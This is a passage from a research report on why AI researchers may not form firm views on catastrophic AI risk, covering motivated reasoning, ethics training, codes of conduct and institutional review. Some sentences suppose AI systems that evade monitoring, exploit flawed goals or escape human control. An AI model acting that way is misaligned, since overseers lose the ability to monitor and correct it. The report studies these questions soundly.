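Experimenters can get around this problem by giving people a stake at random. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of such experiments, based on a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Participants read the same 27 pages of evidence and were randomly assigned a side. They then predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material, and could earn a bonus for a close guess.

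Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that the plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice the defendants'. The roles were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have started with similar beliefs. The bonus gave them a reason to be accurate, so they probably weren't just bluffing.

A 1995 version of the experiment varied when participants learned which side they were on. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that it should be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to distort an estimate one has already made. Golman and colleagues report that participants who knew their role before reading the evidence were far more biased and more likely to end up in a costly dispute. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and also found fewer settlements among people who knew their role first, but the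 effect was substantially smaller, so the direction of the result is better established than its size.

Most AI researchers are like the participants who learned their role first, because they choose the field, and often a speciality within it, before studying the arguments about catastrophe. Expertise may not protect them from bias. Babcock and colleagues cite signs of the same bias in experienced trial lawyers and in people who negotiate teachers' contracts, and Stark and Milyavsky say earlier research found it in lawyers and law students who were representing a side. But AI researchers may be more restrained than people who openly represent a side, because scientists are expected to follow the evidence.

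Babcock and colleagues also found a remedy. They divided 98 business students into 49 pairs and asked the students in some pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Among the other pairs, 35% failed to settle, and the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average. Among pairs who had made the lists, 4% failed to settle and the average gap was $4,676. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were not.

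Scientists' conclusions also vary with who pays them. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the reviews whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. The gap is usually much narrower. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and medical device studies funded by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

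These differences can arise without motivated reasoning. A company can fund scientists who already agree with it, test its product against a weak competitor or leave disappointing results unpublished. The reviews are good evidence that readers should check who paid for a study, but weaker evidence that money changes what an individual scientist believes.

### Do company researchers worry less?

If salaries and shares affected researchers' judgement, we might expect people at companies to dismiss the danger more often than academics do. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Safety researchers were far less inclined to do so.

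The difference between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. Judging from Field's averages, only about 14 people from industry answered. Given how widely opinions varied, two groups of these sizes with the same underlying views would differ by at least 0.3 points about 40% of the time. Industry respondents were also less inclined than academics to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 compared with 2.29), which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had a financial motive.

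Chance can't plausibly explain the much larger gap between academics and safety researchers. But most of the safety researchers came from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey, and people tend to apply for AI safety fellowships because they are already worried about AI.

The London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was far larger, and found that researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% compared with 4%). But more of them also named jobs (9% compared with 7%), a worry that goes against the interests of employers that sell automation.

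The question about training data is a better test of financial motives, because a requirement to get permission from every writer and artist would cost AI companies a great deal. In industry, 43% of researchers wanted such a requirement, compared with 47% in academia, which wasn't a significant difference. This is evidence against a strong effect of employment on opinion, but it doesn't rule one out, because many of the industry researchers probably worked for firms that don't train large models and would lose little from it. AI Impacts also found no difference between the sectors in the median estimate of extinction risk.

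Even a real difference between sectors could come entirely from who chooses to work where. Suppose 400 of 1,000 new graduates think the public worries too much about AI. If 60% of those 400 take company jobs, and 40% of the other 600 do, then companies hire 480 people, half of whom think the public worries too much. Of the 520 who go elsewhere, 31% think so. The sectors now differ by 19 percentage points even though nobody has changed their mind. Stronger sorting of the same kind would explain why safety researchers are so worried.

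Selection can hide a workplace's effect on opinion as well as imitate one. Field, Douglas and Krueger's interviewees noted that the leading AI companies attract "deep believers" in advanced AI. If those companies recruited unusually worried people and then made them less worried, their staff could end up with the same average opinion as academics. Neither survey can distinguish this from a workplace that has no effect.

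### "Looking the other way"

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, described the experience of motivated reasoning in detail in an August 2023 essay about how he had changed his mind, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

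Bengio started his research career in 1986 and for most of it didn't consider how people might misuse the results. He later read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of advanced AI. He understood the argument but kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" about misuse and catastrophe. He did think about other harms, and helped produce a declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018.

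He had set aside the risk of catastrophe because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He also expected large benefits long before any such danger, and it seemed difficult to design safety measures for systems nobody could yet describe. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

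Bengio wrote that this was painful to accept because it meant questioning the value of his work and his sense of himself as someone doing good. In an interview with Goldman (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, he called the earlier attitude "motivated cognition", in which people don't "even allow certain thoughts to arise" if those thoughts threaten who they think they are.

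Bengio's account is good evidence that a researcher can know the main argument for concern and still not follow it up, but it is weaker evidence about why. Many of his colleagues also thought human-level AI was far away, and ChatGPT was evidence that they were wrong. Someone with no stake could have set the risk aside in 2019 and become worried in 2023 for the same reasons. A motive might still explain why Bengio didn't examine his assumptions sooner.

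Bengio may also be judging his earlier self too harshly, because people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were. Accounts like his are a biased sample too, since a researcher who re-examined the question and remained unworried has much less reason to publish an essay about it.

### Who else has something at stake?

Bengio wrote that people on both sides, including him, should look for the feelings behind their certainty. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he also said he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". If so, he reached his conclusion against his wishes, which is a point in its favour. But someone who has issued public warnings may also want to be proved right.

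Bengio's later optimism is open to the same suspicion. By January 2026 he had become more hopeful "by a big margin", and he credited research at LawZero, the nonprofit he had launched the previous year. LawZero is trying to build AI that makes honest predictions but has no goals of its own. Bengio has a reason to want his own project to be the solution, and he acknowledged that most researchers who focus on catastrophic risk don't share his confidence, though neither fact shows that the method will fail.

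Safety researchers also have a stake in how serious the risk is judged to be. One who decided that the danger was negligible could lose a grant, friends and a sense of purpose. LawZero's funders include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute, which both support work on existential risk. An organisation that depends on such money has a reason to keep finding the risk serious.

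Company leaders who warn of danger have mixed incentives. A warning implies that their product is powerful, which may attract investors, and it may lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But it can also turn the public against them or bring regulation that costs them money. Bengio told Goldman that competition encourages companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to see their own work as inherently beneficial. People in that position could be motivated to believe that AI is dangerous in general but safer in their hands.

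Sceptics are no more neutral. O'Donovan and colleagues sensibly advise caution about risk assessments from people with political or financial stakes. But they have a stake too, since they study the relationship between science and the public and their paper recommends more dialogue between the two. An academic who criticises the focus on extinction may be competing with safety researchers for grants and governments' attention.

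These interests vary greatly in size, since shares in an AI company can be worth far more than a nonprofit salary. A larger stake is a reason to check someone's argument more carefully, but it doesn't prove the argument wrong. Accusing opponents of bias probably won't help much if they react like the participants in the bargaining experiments. Asking people on each side to write down the best evidence against their own view might work better. A researcher with no view could write down the best evidence for each side, which would bring them closer to forming a view.

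### A study that could settle it

To isolate motivated reasoning, a study would have to change what researchers want to be true without changing what they know. Suppose a research funder wanted to try an extra safety review that would take each grant-holder several weeks, but had the resources to review only half of them. It could choose that half by lottery and announce that the review will go ahead only if an independent panel finds good evidence that a certain training method makes AI systems evade monitoring. This would give only the chosen researchers a reason to hope the evidence is weak.

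Everyone would estimate the chance that the method has this effect, read the same file of evidence and estimate it again. The panel wouldn't see their answers, so nobody could gain by exaggerating, and the funder would pay a bonus for accuracy once further tests had settled the question. The experimenters could calculate the likelihood ratio each person had used from that person's two estimates. If it averaged 3 among the researchers with nothing at stake and 1.5 among the others, motivated reasoning would be the best explanation, because the groups were assigned at random.

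The experimenters could tell some of the chosen researchers about the lottery only after they had read the file. If these researchers treated the evidence fairly while those who knew beforehand discounted it, the bias would have entered during reading, as it seems to have in the bargaining experiments. The experimenters could also test for information avoidance by offering researchers $10 to read a short summary of further results and recording who declined. A few weeks later, they could ask the original question again in different words, and ask for reasons. If the chosen researchers were less likely to hold a firm view by then, a motive would have helped to prevent them from forming one.

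The study would need about 250 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, making it several times larger than Field's. The stake would also be small, since a few weeks of paperwork matter much less than a career. Nobody can assign careers at random, but researchers could survey doctoral students before they apply for jobs and again some years later. If those who join companies were already less worried as students, selection would explain the difference between sectors. If they became less worried only after being hired, the job probably changed their minds, though the cause could be colleagues or new knowledge rather than money.

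## Do training and codes of conduct change what researchers think and do?

A course could introduce the arguments about catastrophic risk to a machine learning researcher who has no view on it, and a code of conduct could make thinking about them part of her job. Courses in research ethics raise people's test scores, but there is much less evidence that they change what scientists do. The best-known experiment with a code for software developers found no effect.

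### Four things a course might change

Suppose a doctoral student attends a lecture about AI systems that exploit mistakes in the goals people give them. She might then explain the problem (knowledge), think her field should take it more seriously (attitude), plan to check her own model for it (intention) and run the check (behaviour). She could stop at any of these points. The engineering students in Cech's study kept saying that ethical responsibility mattered while they lost interest in how people use technology. She might also run the check without holding the attitude, for example because her supervisor requires it.

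Having a firm view is different from all four. A student might follow the lecture, find what she thinks is a flaw in the argument and decide that the risk is tiny. She has then formed a view, even though she is less concerned than before and plans to do nothing. So a rise in concern after a course doesn't show that people have made up their minds. If they could give reasons, and gave the same answer some months later, that would be better evidence.

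Hardly anyone collects good evidence on whether training changes what researchers think and do. Many young scientists take courses in the "responsible conduct of research", which cover topics such as honest reporting, authorship and the consent of participants. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (Van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) examined 162 articles on evaluating these courses. About two-thirds of the articles did not describe their questionnaires as validated, meaning checked to see whether they measure what they are meant to. The reviewers found 15 questionnaires on research practice that had at least some evidence of validity.

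Only two of the 15 questionnaires asked about behaviour, and those asked about other people's conduct slightly more often than about the respondent's own. None had evidence that the same person would give the same answers twice, so random guessing could go unnoticed. Three asked about the effects of research on society, but none covered ethical concerns about new technologies. The closest was a question about what scientists should do if they discover that their findings could have serious and harmful consequences. These questionnaires would therefore barely detect a change even if a course left every student with a considered view of catastrophic AI risk.

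### How much do scores improve?

*A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 evaluations of ethics courses for scientists and found that the courses were modestly effective overall. The results depended on what the courses taught and how, but also on the evaluator's field and choice of test.

Later reviews separated the outcomes and reported each result as an effect size, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. According to Katsarov and colleagues (2021), a 2017 review by Watts and colleagues found average effects of 0.78 for knowledge, 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgement. Katsarov's team then did a narrower review of 30 studies, leaving out general professional ethics, such as courses for nurses that didn't deal with research. The right-hand column of the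 table puts their results in a form that is easier to picture, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Results combined | People | Average effect | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person would outscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules and concepts | 28 | 1,086 | 0.64 | 74% |
| Judgement about what to do | 23 | 803 | 0.41 | 66% |
| Sensitivity (noticing an ethical problem) | 13 | 407 | 0.42 | 66% |
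| Attitude | 6 | 184 | 0.46 | 68% |
| Behaviour | 5 | 121 | 0.69 | 75% |

The bottom row is the weakest evidence about what scientists do, although its result looks the most encouraging. The reviewers defined behaviour as "actual or planned" and included measures of moral courage and of people's confidence in their own abilities. One behavioural measure was how carelessly people filled in a questionnaire. The result therefore mixes intention with behaviour. It also comes from only 121 people, and the true average could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.36 and 1.03.

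Some of the other figures may be too high. The reviewers found signs that studies without a comparison group overestimate the effects of courses, especially on knowledge. They also estimated that three studies with disappointing results for judgement might be missing from the literature, and that including them would lower the average effect on judgement to 0.33. Results have been worse in business, where *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) found that courses had a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness.

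A course can even do harm. Van Loon and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Antes, Wang and colleagues, *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research*, as evidence that courses can have both good and bad effects on researchers' behaviour. The study scored the decisions people made in response to ethical problems and how they reached them. These scores measure judgement more than behaviour, but they are still a reason not to assume that any course is better than none.

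People who teach research integrity courses often acknowledge that they don't know whether the courses work. *Ten tips for teaching research integrity to early career students*, written by organisers who had taught one for two decades, reports that they couldn't prove it had changed anyone's practice, though students' feedback suggested that it made them reflect on things they wouldn't normally think about. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* cites the ethics educator Michael Kalichman, who says we don't know whether such education works.

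### Students who bought less meat

Better evidence on behaviour comes from two trials described in *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication*. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues taught students about the ethics of eating meat and then looked at what they bought for lunch. In the original trial, the researchers randomly assigned students to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Before the class, meat made up 52% of purchases in both groups. Afterwards it fell to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other.

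The study measured behaviour with campus dining card records instead of students' own reports, which makes it much stronger evidence than most of the studies in the meta-analyses. The drop of seven percentage points isn't large, but it came from an ordinary class and a short discussion.

Choosing lunch is still very different from pursuing a research career. A student chooses lunch every day, can change her mind freely, and doesn't need anyone's permission. A machine learning researcher who became worried about catastrophic risk might have to persuade a supervisor, a funder and several co-authors before she could do anything differently. The class also examined one specific act that nearly all the students performed. A course for AI researchers might be more likely to change behaviour if it dealt with a similarly specific question, such as whether to test a model for dangerous abilities before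 releasing it, rather than the future of civilisation.

### What made the better courses work?

Katsarov and colleagues compared three styles of teaching. Theoretical courses avoided concrete problems. In deliberative courses, students discussed cases, a method many teachers consider the best. In practical courses, students imagined facing a problem themselves, including the emotions and social pressures, often through role play.

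Practical courses did best, with average effects of 1.01 on knowledge and 0.63 on judgement. Deliberative courses averaged 0.48 and 0.13, and the 0.13 was too small to distinguish from no effect. Deciding what an imaginary scientist should do may be easy, and a student may learn more from working out how to tell her own supervisor that their paper has a problem.

Teaching the rules had mixed effects. Courses in which students applied ethical guidelines raised knowledge by 0.81, about twice as much as courses that covered the guidelines superficially. But they did no better on judgement, and courses without guidelines tended to be the most effective across all outcomes. Katsarov's team suggest that people may resist conclusions they haven't reached themselves, or think less hard when they already have the answer. If so, a lecturer who starts by telling students what to believe about AI risk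 could make them less likely to form a firm view of their own.

Watts and colleagues found an average effect of 0.61 for courses under eight hours and 0.39 for those of 16 hours or more. Katsarov and colleagues suspected that the two groups had faced different tests, which could produce such a gap even if length made no difference. Suppose courses of any length improve knowledge by 0.7 and judgement by 0.3. If eight of ten short courses test knowledge and two test judgement, their average is 0.62. If two of ten long courses test knowledge and eight test judgement, their average is 0.38. When Katsarov's team analysed knowledge and judgement separately, longer courses were neither better nor worse, although courses under five hours did seem weaker across all outcomes combined.

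Compulsory courses increased participants' knowledge less than voluntary ones did, perhaps because volunteers were keener to learn. This makes it harder to teach AI researchers about catastrophic risk, because those who have never thought about it might gain most from a course but are unlikely to volunteer, so an institution would have to require them to attend.

Some of these findings are more reliable than others. The reviewers tried hundreds of statistical models and kept the ones that fitted best. The best model for judgement explained 98% of the differences between groups of courses, but with so many models to choose from and only 23 results, some of that fit could be luck. The reviewers had predicted before looking at the data that practical courses would improve judgement, so that result is fairly credible. They hadn't expected courses without guidelines to do better overall, so that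 finding needs confirming.

### Teaching biologists about misuse

Most of the courses in these reviews were about honest research, not research that others could misuse. The obvious place to look for training on misuse is biology, where organisations have been trying to educate scientists about it for about two decades.

In autumn 2006, the US Department of Energy held discussions about biological weapons, dual-use research and codes of conduct at nine of its national laboratories. *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences* (Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey sent more than a year later to attendees and other contacts at the laboratories. It received 47 usable responses, about 27 of them from attendees.

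Few respondents had changed how they did their research in the previous two years because of dual-use concerns, but over 68% had discussed the subject with managers, colleagues or members of biosafety committees. Burkbank and colleagues concluded that education is valuable because it raises awareness and equips scientists to manage risk, not because it changes what they study. That may be true, but nobody had surveyed the scientists before the sessions, and they were unusually well informed. Half thought their current work had dual-use potential and 38% had served on a biosafety committee, so they would probably have discussed misuse without the sessions.

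The evaluators mention only one difference between people who had attended the sessions and people who had not. Attendees were more likely to think that scientists could reduce the threat by limiting what they disclose about their research in private conversation, but it was unclear whether the difference was significant. The rest of the survey mostly covers what people thought of the sessions. For example, 29% thought the training materials were less than effective, and 81% would have preferred to learn online.

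Students have had even fewer chances to learn about misuse. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011), a National Research Council committee reviewed what universities were teaching. Of 142 life science courses at 57 European universities, three offered an optional module on biosecurity (protecting biology from theft and misuse), and another 36 mentioned it. In Japan, 138 of 197 degree courses had a module on bioethics, but researchers found only three modules on biosecurity. These figures came largely from online course descriptions, so they miss what supervisors teach in the laboratory. The committee noted that few of the courses it found used teaching methods that research on learning had shown to work.

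The committee describes some pilot courses, whose organisers mostly asked students what they thought of the teaching. In one, half of the students wanted to learn more about misuse, and the sessions seemed to work best in small groups where students took an active part. That interest is encouraging, but it doesn't show that students learned anything or changed their behaviour. Results from the 2018 survey of synthetic biology students were also used to design a workshop, which was tested with teams from the iGEM competition. The survey found a gap in university teaching, which is a good reason to hold workshops but doesn't show that this one had a lasting effect.

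Dando and Rappert's seminars may have influenced universities more than the scientists who attended. A seminar that changes no one's mind on the day could still matter if someone in the audience runs a degree programme. By the time of the 2011 review, the two researchers had held more than 130 seminars for some 2,500 people in 15 countries, and the contacts they made helped colleagues introduce new teaching in several of those countries. At Uppsala University in Sweden, two 45-minute lectures became part of existing ethics courses. In South Africa, a similar effort stalled because it needed a government endorsement that hadn't come.

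More than a decade after that review, Lee, Chen and Marwaha (2023), in *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula*, still thought biosecurity education was lacking. American graduate programmes funded by the National Institutes of Health must train students in responsible research, but the required topics don't include biosecurity. Lee and colleagues list 17 things young scientists should learn to do, including recognising, preventing or mitigating existential risks from scientific advances. A course on catastrophic AI risk might have a similar aim, but the list is a proposal, and the paper presents no evidence about how to teach what is on it.

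### An evening at Harvard, and courses in AI safety

For AI, Kestin and Soares carried out one of the few before-and-after studies at their Harvard event. About 180 people attended a 13-minute talk, followed by 35 minutes of conversation and 13 minutes of questions. Of these, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, but Kestin and Soares could match only 89 across the two. Among those 89, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most (54) gave the same answer both times.

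The survey measured attitudes on a single evening. It had no questions about what attendees planned to do, and nobody contacted them later to see whether the change had lasted. There was also no comparison group, so the effect of the arguments is hard to separate from the effect of answering the same questions twice in a room full of worried people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates, although the survey was anonymous.

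The audience was also very different from the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, whose median estimate was 5%. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for the increase to 96% afterward to be any larger.

The share who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. In the survey, "completely confident" meant having a "firm, unchangeable view", which is nearly the opposite of what this report means by a firm view. Someone who has thought about a question and can give reasons for their answer should also be able to say what would change it.

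Longer courses in AI safety might have more effect, but it is hard to tell from their graduates, because programmes such as MATS mostly train people who already want to work on the subject. If most graduates go on to do so, that is evidence about behaviour, and better evidence than most research ethics courses can offer, but it partly reflects whom the programme admitted. Comparing graduates with applicants who only just missed a place would be more informative, because the two groups should have been similarly interested at the start. Even very good results would be little evidence about how training affects researchers who have no view, since they rarely apply.

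### How could a code change anything?

A code of conduct could influence people in three ways. It could make them aware of a duty. It could set a norm, so that they expect their colleagues to behave in a certain way and to disapprove if they themselves don't. It could also allow an organisation to punish people who break it.

Informing people is the easiest of these aims to achieve, but for catastrophic AI risk it may not help much. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, two-thirds of researchers already thought that the people who create AI should be responsible for its effects, so they would learn nothing new from a code that repeated this. A code could be more useful if it included definite guidance, such as which kinds of experiment call for advice from a colleague.

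A norm could do more, because having no opinion about catastrophic risk can currently look like professional modesty. If a code of conduct stated that researchers should be able to explain what could go wrong with their work, having no opinion might start to look careless, but only if colleagues took the code seriously enough to ask for that explanation.

The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional computing society, treats violations of its code of ethics as inconsistent with membership. That is a mild threat to machine learning researchers, who don't need to be members to do their jobs, whereas a doctor who loses her licence can't practise. Sanctions also depend on somebody being able to detect a breach. An organisation could discipline someone for releasing a dangerous model without testing it, but could hardly discipline them for never having wondered whether AI might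 escape human control.

### Telling developers to consider the code

In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the effect of the ACM's code by asking 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 imagined situations involving ethical decisions. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code, and found no observable difference between their answers and those of a control group.

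The test measured judgement or intention right after participants saw the code, which gave the code a fairly good chance to work. A developer facing a difficult decision ordinarily probably wouldn't have the code in front of her or anyone telling her to use it. If the code has no effect under the test's conditions, it is unlikely to have much effect on someone who read it once when she joined.

The experiment can't rule out a small effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, it could reliably detect only a difference in average scores of at least about 0.4 on the scale used in the meta-analyses. An average course improves judgement by roughly that much, and few people would expect a page of principles to do as well. The experiment also tested only whether a code informs people. Norms and sanctions take time and involve other people, so an experiment in which individuals answer questions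 once couldn't show whether either works.

The result fits Katsarov and colleagues' finding that guidelines improved people's knowledge but not their judgement. A developer who reads that she should avoid harm still has to work out whether a particular feature is harmful, which is usually the hard part.

### Guidelines for chemists and biologists

Chemistry and biology both have international guidelines about misuse. In 2015, a group of chemists from more than 20 countries, working with the OPCW, drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines. Their central principle is that people should use achievements in chemistry to benefit humankind and protect the environment. Other parts cover education, safety and security, oversight, accountability, and the need for chemists to be aware that others could misuse chemicals, including as weapons. The guidelines are meant to help universities, companies and chemical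 societies write their own codes, and are not a code themselves.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 do much the same for biology. Scientists at Tianjin University in China and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States developed them with the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies that has also endorsed them. The ten principles include obeying the law, assessing the risks of research at every stage, training scientists and taking care over how results are published.

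It is hard to find evidence that either set of guidelines has changed what scientists think or do. Lee and colleagues hope that biosecurity education designed with the Tianjin guidelines in mind will help establish norms among scientists, but they report no results. Endorsements show only that an academy's leaders approve of a text, not that doctoral students in its member countries have read it.

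Ten years before the Hague guidelines, the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, warned in *The roles of codes of conduct* (2005) that it is extremely hard to list principles for all scientific work without producing "bland and generic statements". It saw clear benefits in more detailed codes for a particular research area and audience. Almost any chemist can agree that chemistry should benefit humankind without thinking about weapons. A principle that AI should benefit humanity would be just as easy for AI researchers to accept.

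### Does it help to write a code?

The Royal Society also argued that producing a code raises awareness among the people it is for and gets them talking about misuse. This is plausible, because people writing a rule about dangerous experiments have to decide which experiments are dangerous, and somebody is bound to disagree. They then have to give reasons and answer objections, which is how people form firm views. A scientist who receives the finished code can sign it without doing any of this.

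If codes help through the process of writing them, most of the benefit goes to the people who write them and those they consult, and each later generation of scientists benefits less. One remedy would be for every laboratory to write its own page of rules and rewrite it when new people arrive, which would also produce the specific codes that the Royal Society preferred. However, the society measured none of this. People who volunteer to help write a code are probably already interested in the subject, so if they know more than their colleagues, writing the code may not be the reason.

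A less demanding option is to use a code to prompt debate. IUPAC, with support from the OPCW, produced four papers of about six pages each on the many uses of chemicals, including one on codes of conduct. According to the National Research Council, the project treated codes as a way to start a debate about what counts as unethical. Its organisers tested the papers in workshops in the UK, Russia, South Korea and Italy, and a teacher can use them for a lecture of an hour or more.

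### Oaths, and what scientists will accept

Some people have suggested that scientists take an oath, as many doctors do. An oath is more personal than a code because the scientist must make a promise aloud or in writing. But it offers little guidance, and a scientist who sees no danger in her work can sincerely swear to avoid harm.

The scientists Burkbank and colleagues surveyed disagreed about an oath to do research responsibly, but overall they didn't think requiring one would make the country safer. They were similarly doubtful about requiring scientists to get a certificate before doing dual-use research. They liked the idea of having a project's lead scientist assess its potential for misuse.

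The 2007 survey of American life scientists found a similar preference. While 86% thought the head of a laboratory should be mainly responsible for training its staff about dual-use research, only 55% thought institutions should make such training mandatory. More lectures and materials for students had 68% support. Respondents seem to have most favored measures that left working scientists in charge.

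These preferences matter because scientists can easily ignore a measure they dislike. But a preference for a measure doesn't show that it works. Laboratory heads may be popular as teachers partly because everyone knows they are busy and won't insist on much. They may also know no more than their staff, in which case making them responsible for training would change very little.

### Which approaches have evidence behind them?

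The table compares the main approaches by the outcome measured and the length of follow-up. It includes Gates's interviews and Field's reading exercise because few other studies have tried to measure such effects on AI researchers.

| Approach | What somebody measured | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising realistic ethical problems | Knowledge and judgement | Often soon after the course | Larger gains than from discussing cases |
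| A class on the ethics of eating meat | Behaviour | Over the following weeks | Students bought less meat than a comparison group |
| An hour's conversation about AI risk | Beliefs and behaviour, as people reported them | Five to six months | About half reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% did something new at work, with no comparison group |
| A public talk on AI risk | Attitude | The same evening | A small rise in concern, with no comparison group |
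| A short passage about AI risk | Attitude | Immediately | No significant change |
| Sessions on biological misuse | Opinions and behaviour, as people reported them | More than a year | Few changed their research, with no earlier survey to compare |
| Telling developers to consider a code | Choices in imagined situations | Immediately | No difference from a control group |
| Writing a code or taking an oath | Only opinions about whether it would help | Not applicable | Effect unknown |

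Practical teaching has the strongest evidence, but that evidence mainly shows improved test scores on subjects other than catastrophic risk. The study of meat-eating is the best evidence that a class can change behaviour, but the change it studied was an easy one. Conversation looks promising for AI researchers, but it has not yet been tested against a comparison group. International guidelines and oaths have little support beyond the approval of the people who recommend them.

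On this evidence, a university that wanted its machine learning students to form a view could still sensibly ask each student to imagine that the system she is building has started to behave dangerously, and to work out how she would notice, whom she would tell and what she would do if that person disagreed. The exercise would take an afternoon. The teacher could leave any guidelines until the end, so that students have their own opinions to compare with them. Some students would probably conclude that their system could never behave dangerously, and they would have to explain why to the rest of the class.

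## Does institutional review make researchers engage?

In institutional review, a committee, funder, journal or conference assesses research for possible harms. A lecturer can make students explain why their systems are safe only until the course ends, but reviewers can ask working researchers to do the same whenever they apply for funding or submit a paper. Review also reaches people who would never volunteer for a course. Reviews in biology and machine learning have easily gotten researchers to write an answer, but there is much less evidence that they got researchers to think about the question.

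### Three points at which review can act

| Point | What the researcher can still change | What she may lose by ignoring the review | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Almost everything, including the research question | The grant | Stanford's Ethics and Society Review |
| Start of work | Methods, materials and precautions | Permission to begin | American rules on dangerous microbes |
| Publication | The wording, and which details to leave out | The paper | Microbiology journals and NeurIPS |

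Most universities already have ethics committees, but these rarely consider harm to society. In the United States, institutional review boards protect participants in experiments. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) quotes a federal rule that the boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board that follows this rule would check that volunteers in a chatbot experiment had consented, but not how the chatbot might affect everyone else.

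Engagement means paying attention to a risk, discussing it and acting on it, and a completed form doesn't prove any of these. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers.

### Dual-use rules in American biology

In 2012 the US government told its funding agencies to look for dual-use research among the projects they supported. In 2014 it required universities to look for it too, by checking whether research involved both one of 15 listed microbes and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment. A 2017 policy added a review of research on microbes that scientists had made more capable of causing a pandemic.

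A list is easy to apply, but it lets everyone whose work isn't on it stop thinking. Most biologists could tell in a minute that they didn't use any of the 15 items on it. The list also left out mousepox, the virus in the experiment that Dando and Rappert discussed at every seminar.

In May 2024 the government replaced its earlier policies with a single, broader one. A year later, as that policy was taking effect, President Trump ordered another replacement and paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a microbe more dangerous by giving it new properties. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order also called for a strategy on research done without federal funding, which earlier policies hadn't covered.

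The United States Government (2026) completed the replacement in July. The new policy bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously damage society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as a microbe that spreads more easily or resists treatment. If a project might produce one of these outcomes, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

The most important change for engagement is that every lead scientist who applies for federal life sciences funding must now decide whether the project could have one of these outcomes and attest to the answer in writing. Universities must train their researchers on the subject every year. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers. A scientist whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise the problem can lead to the loss of up to five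 years of federal life sciences funding.

These penalties make the question hard to ignore, but the policy is vague about the right answer. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article from 虎嗅网, reports that the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter oversight, thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict. A scientist who can't tell whether the policy covers her work might think hard about how that work could be misused. She might also ask a university lawyer what to write, or choose a different microbe.

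It is too early to know which response is most common. The policy gave funding agencies until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees and training. As of September, the *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research, kept suspect projects paused until NIH had set its own requirements.

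The policy has little effect on AI. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if a team uses software to design a new microbe, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. The restrictions apply once somebody proposes to make the microbe. A machine learning researcher who builds the design software without a life sciences grant wouldn't have to fill in any forms under the policy.

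### What do biosafety staff think of the rules?

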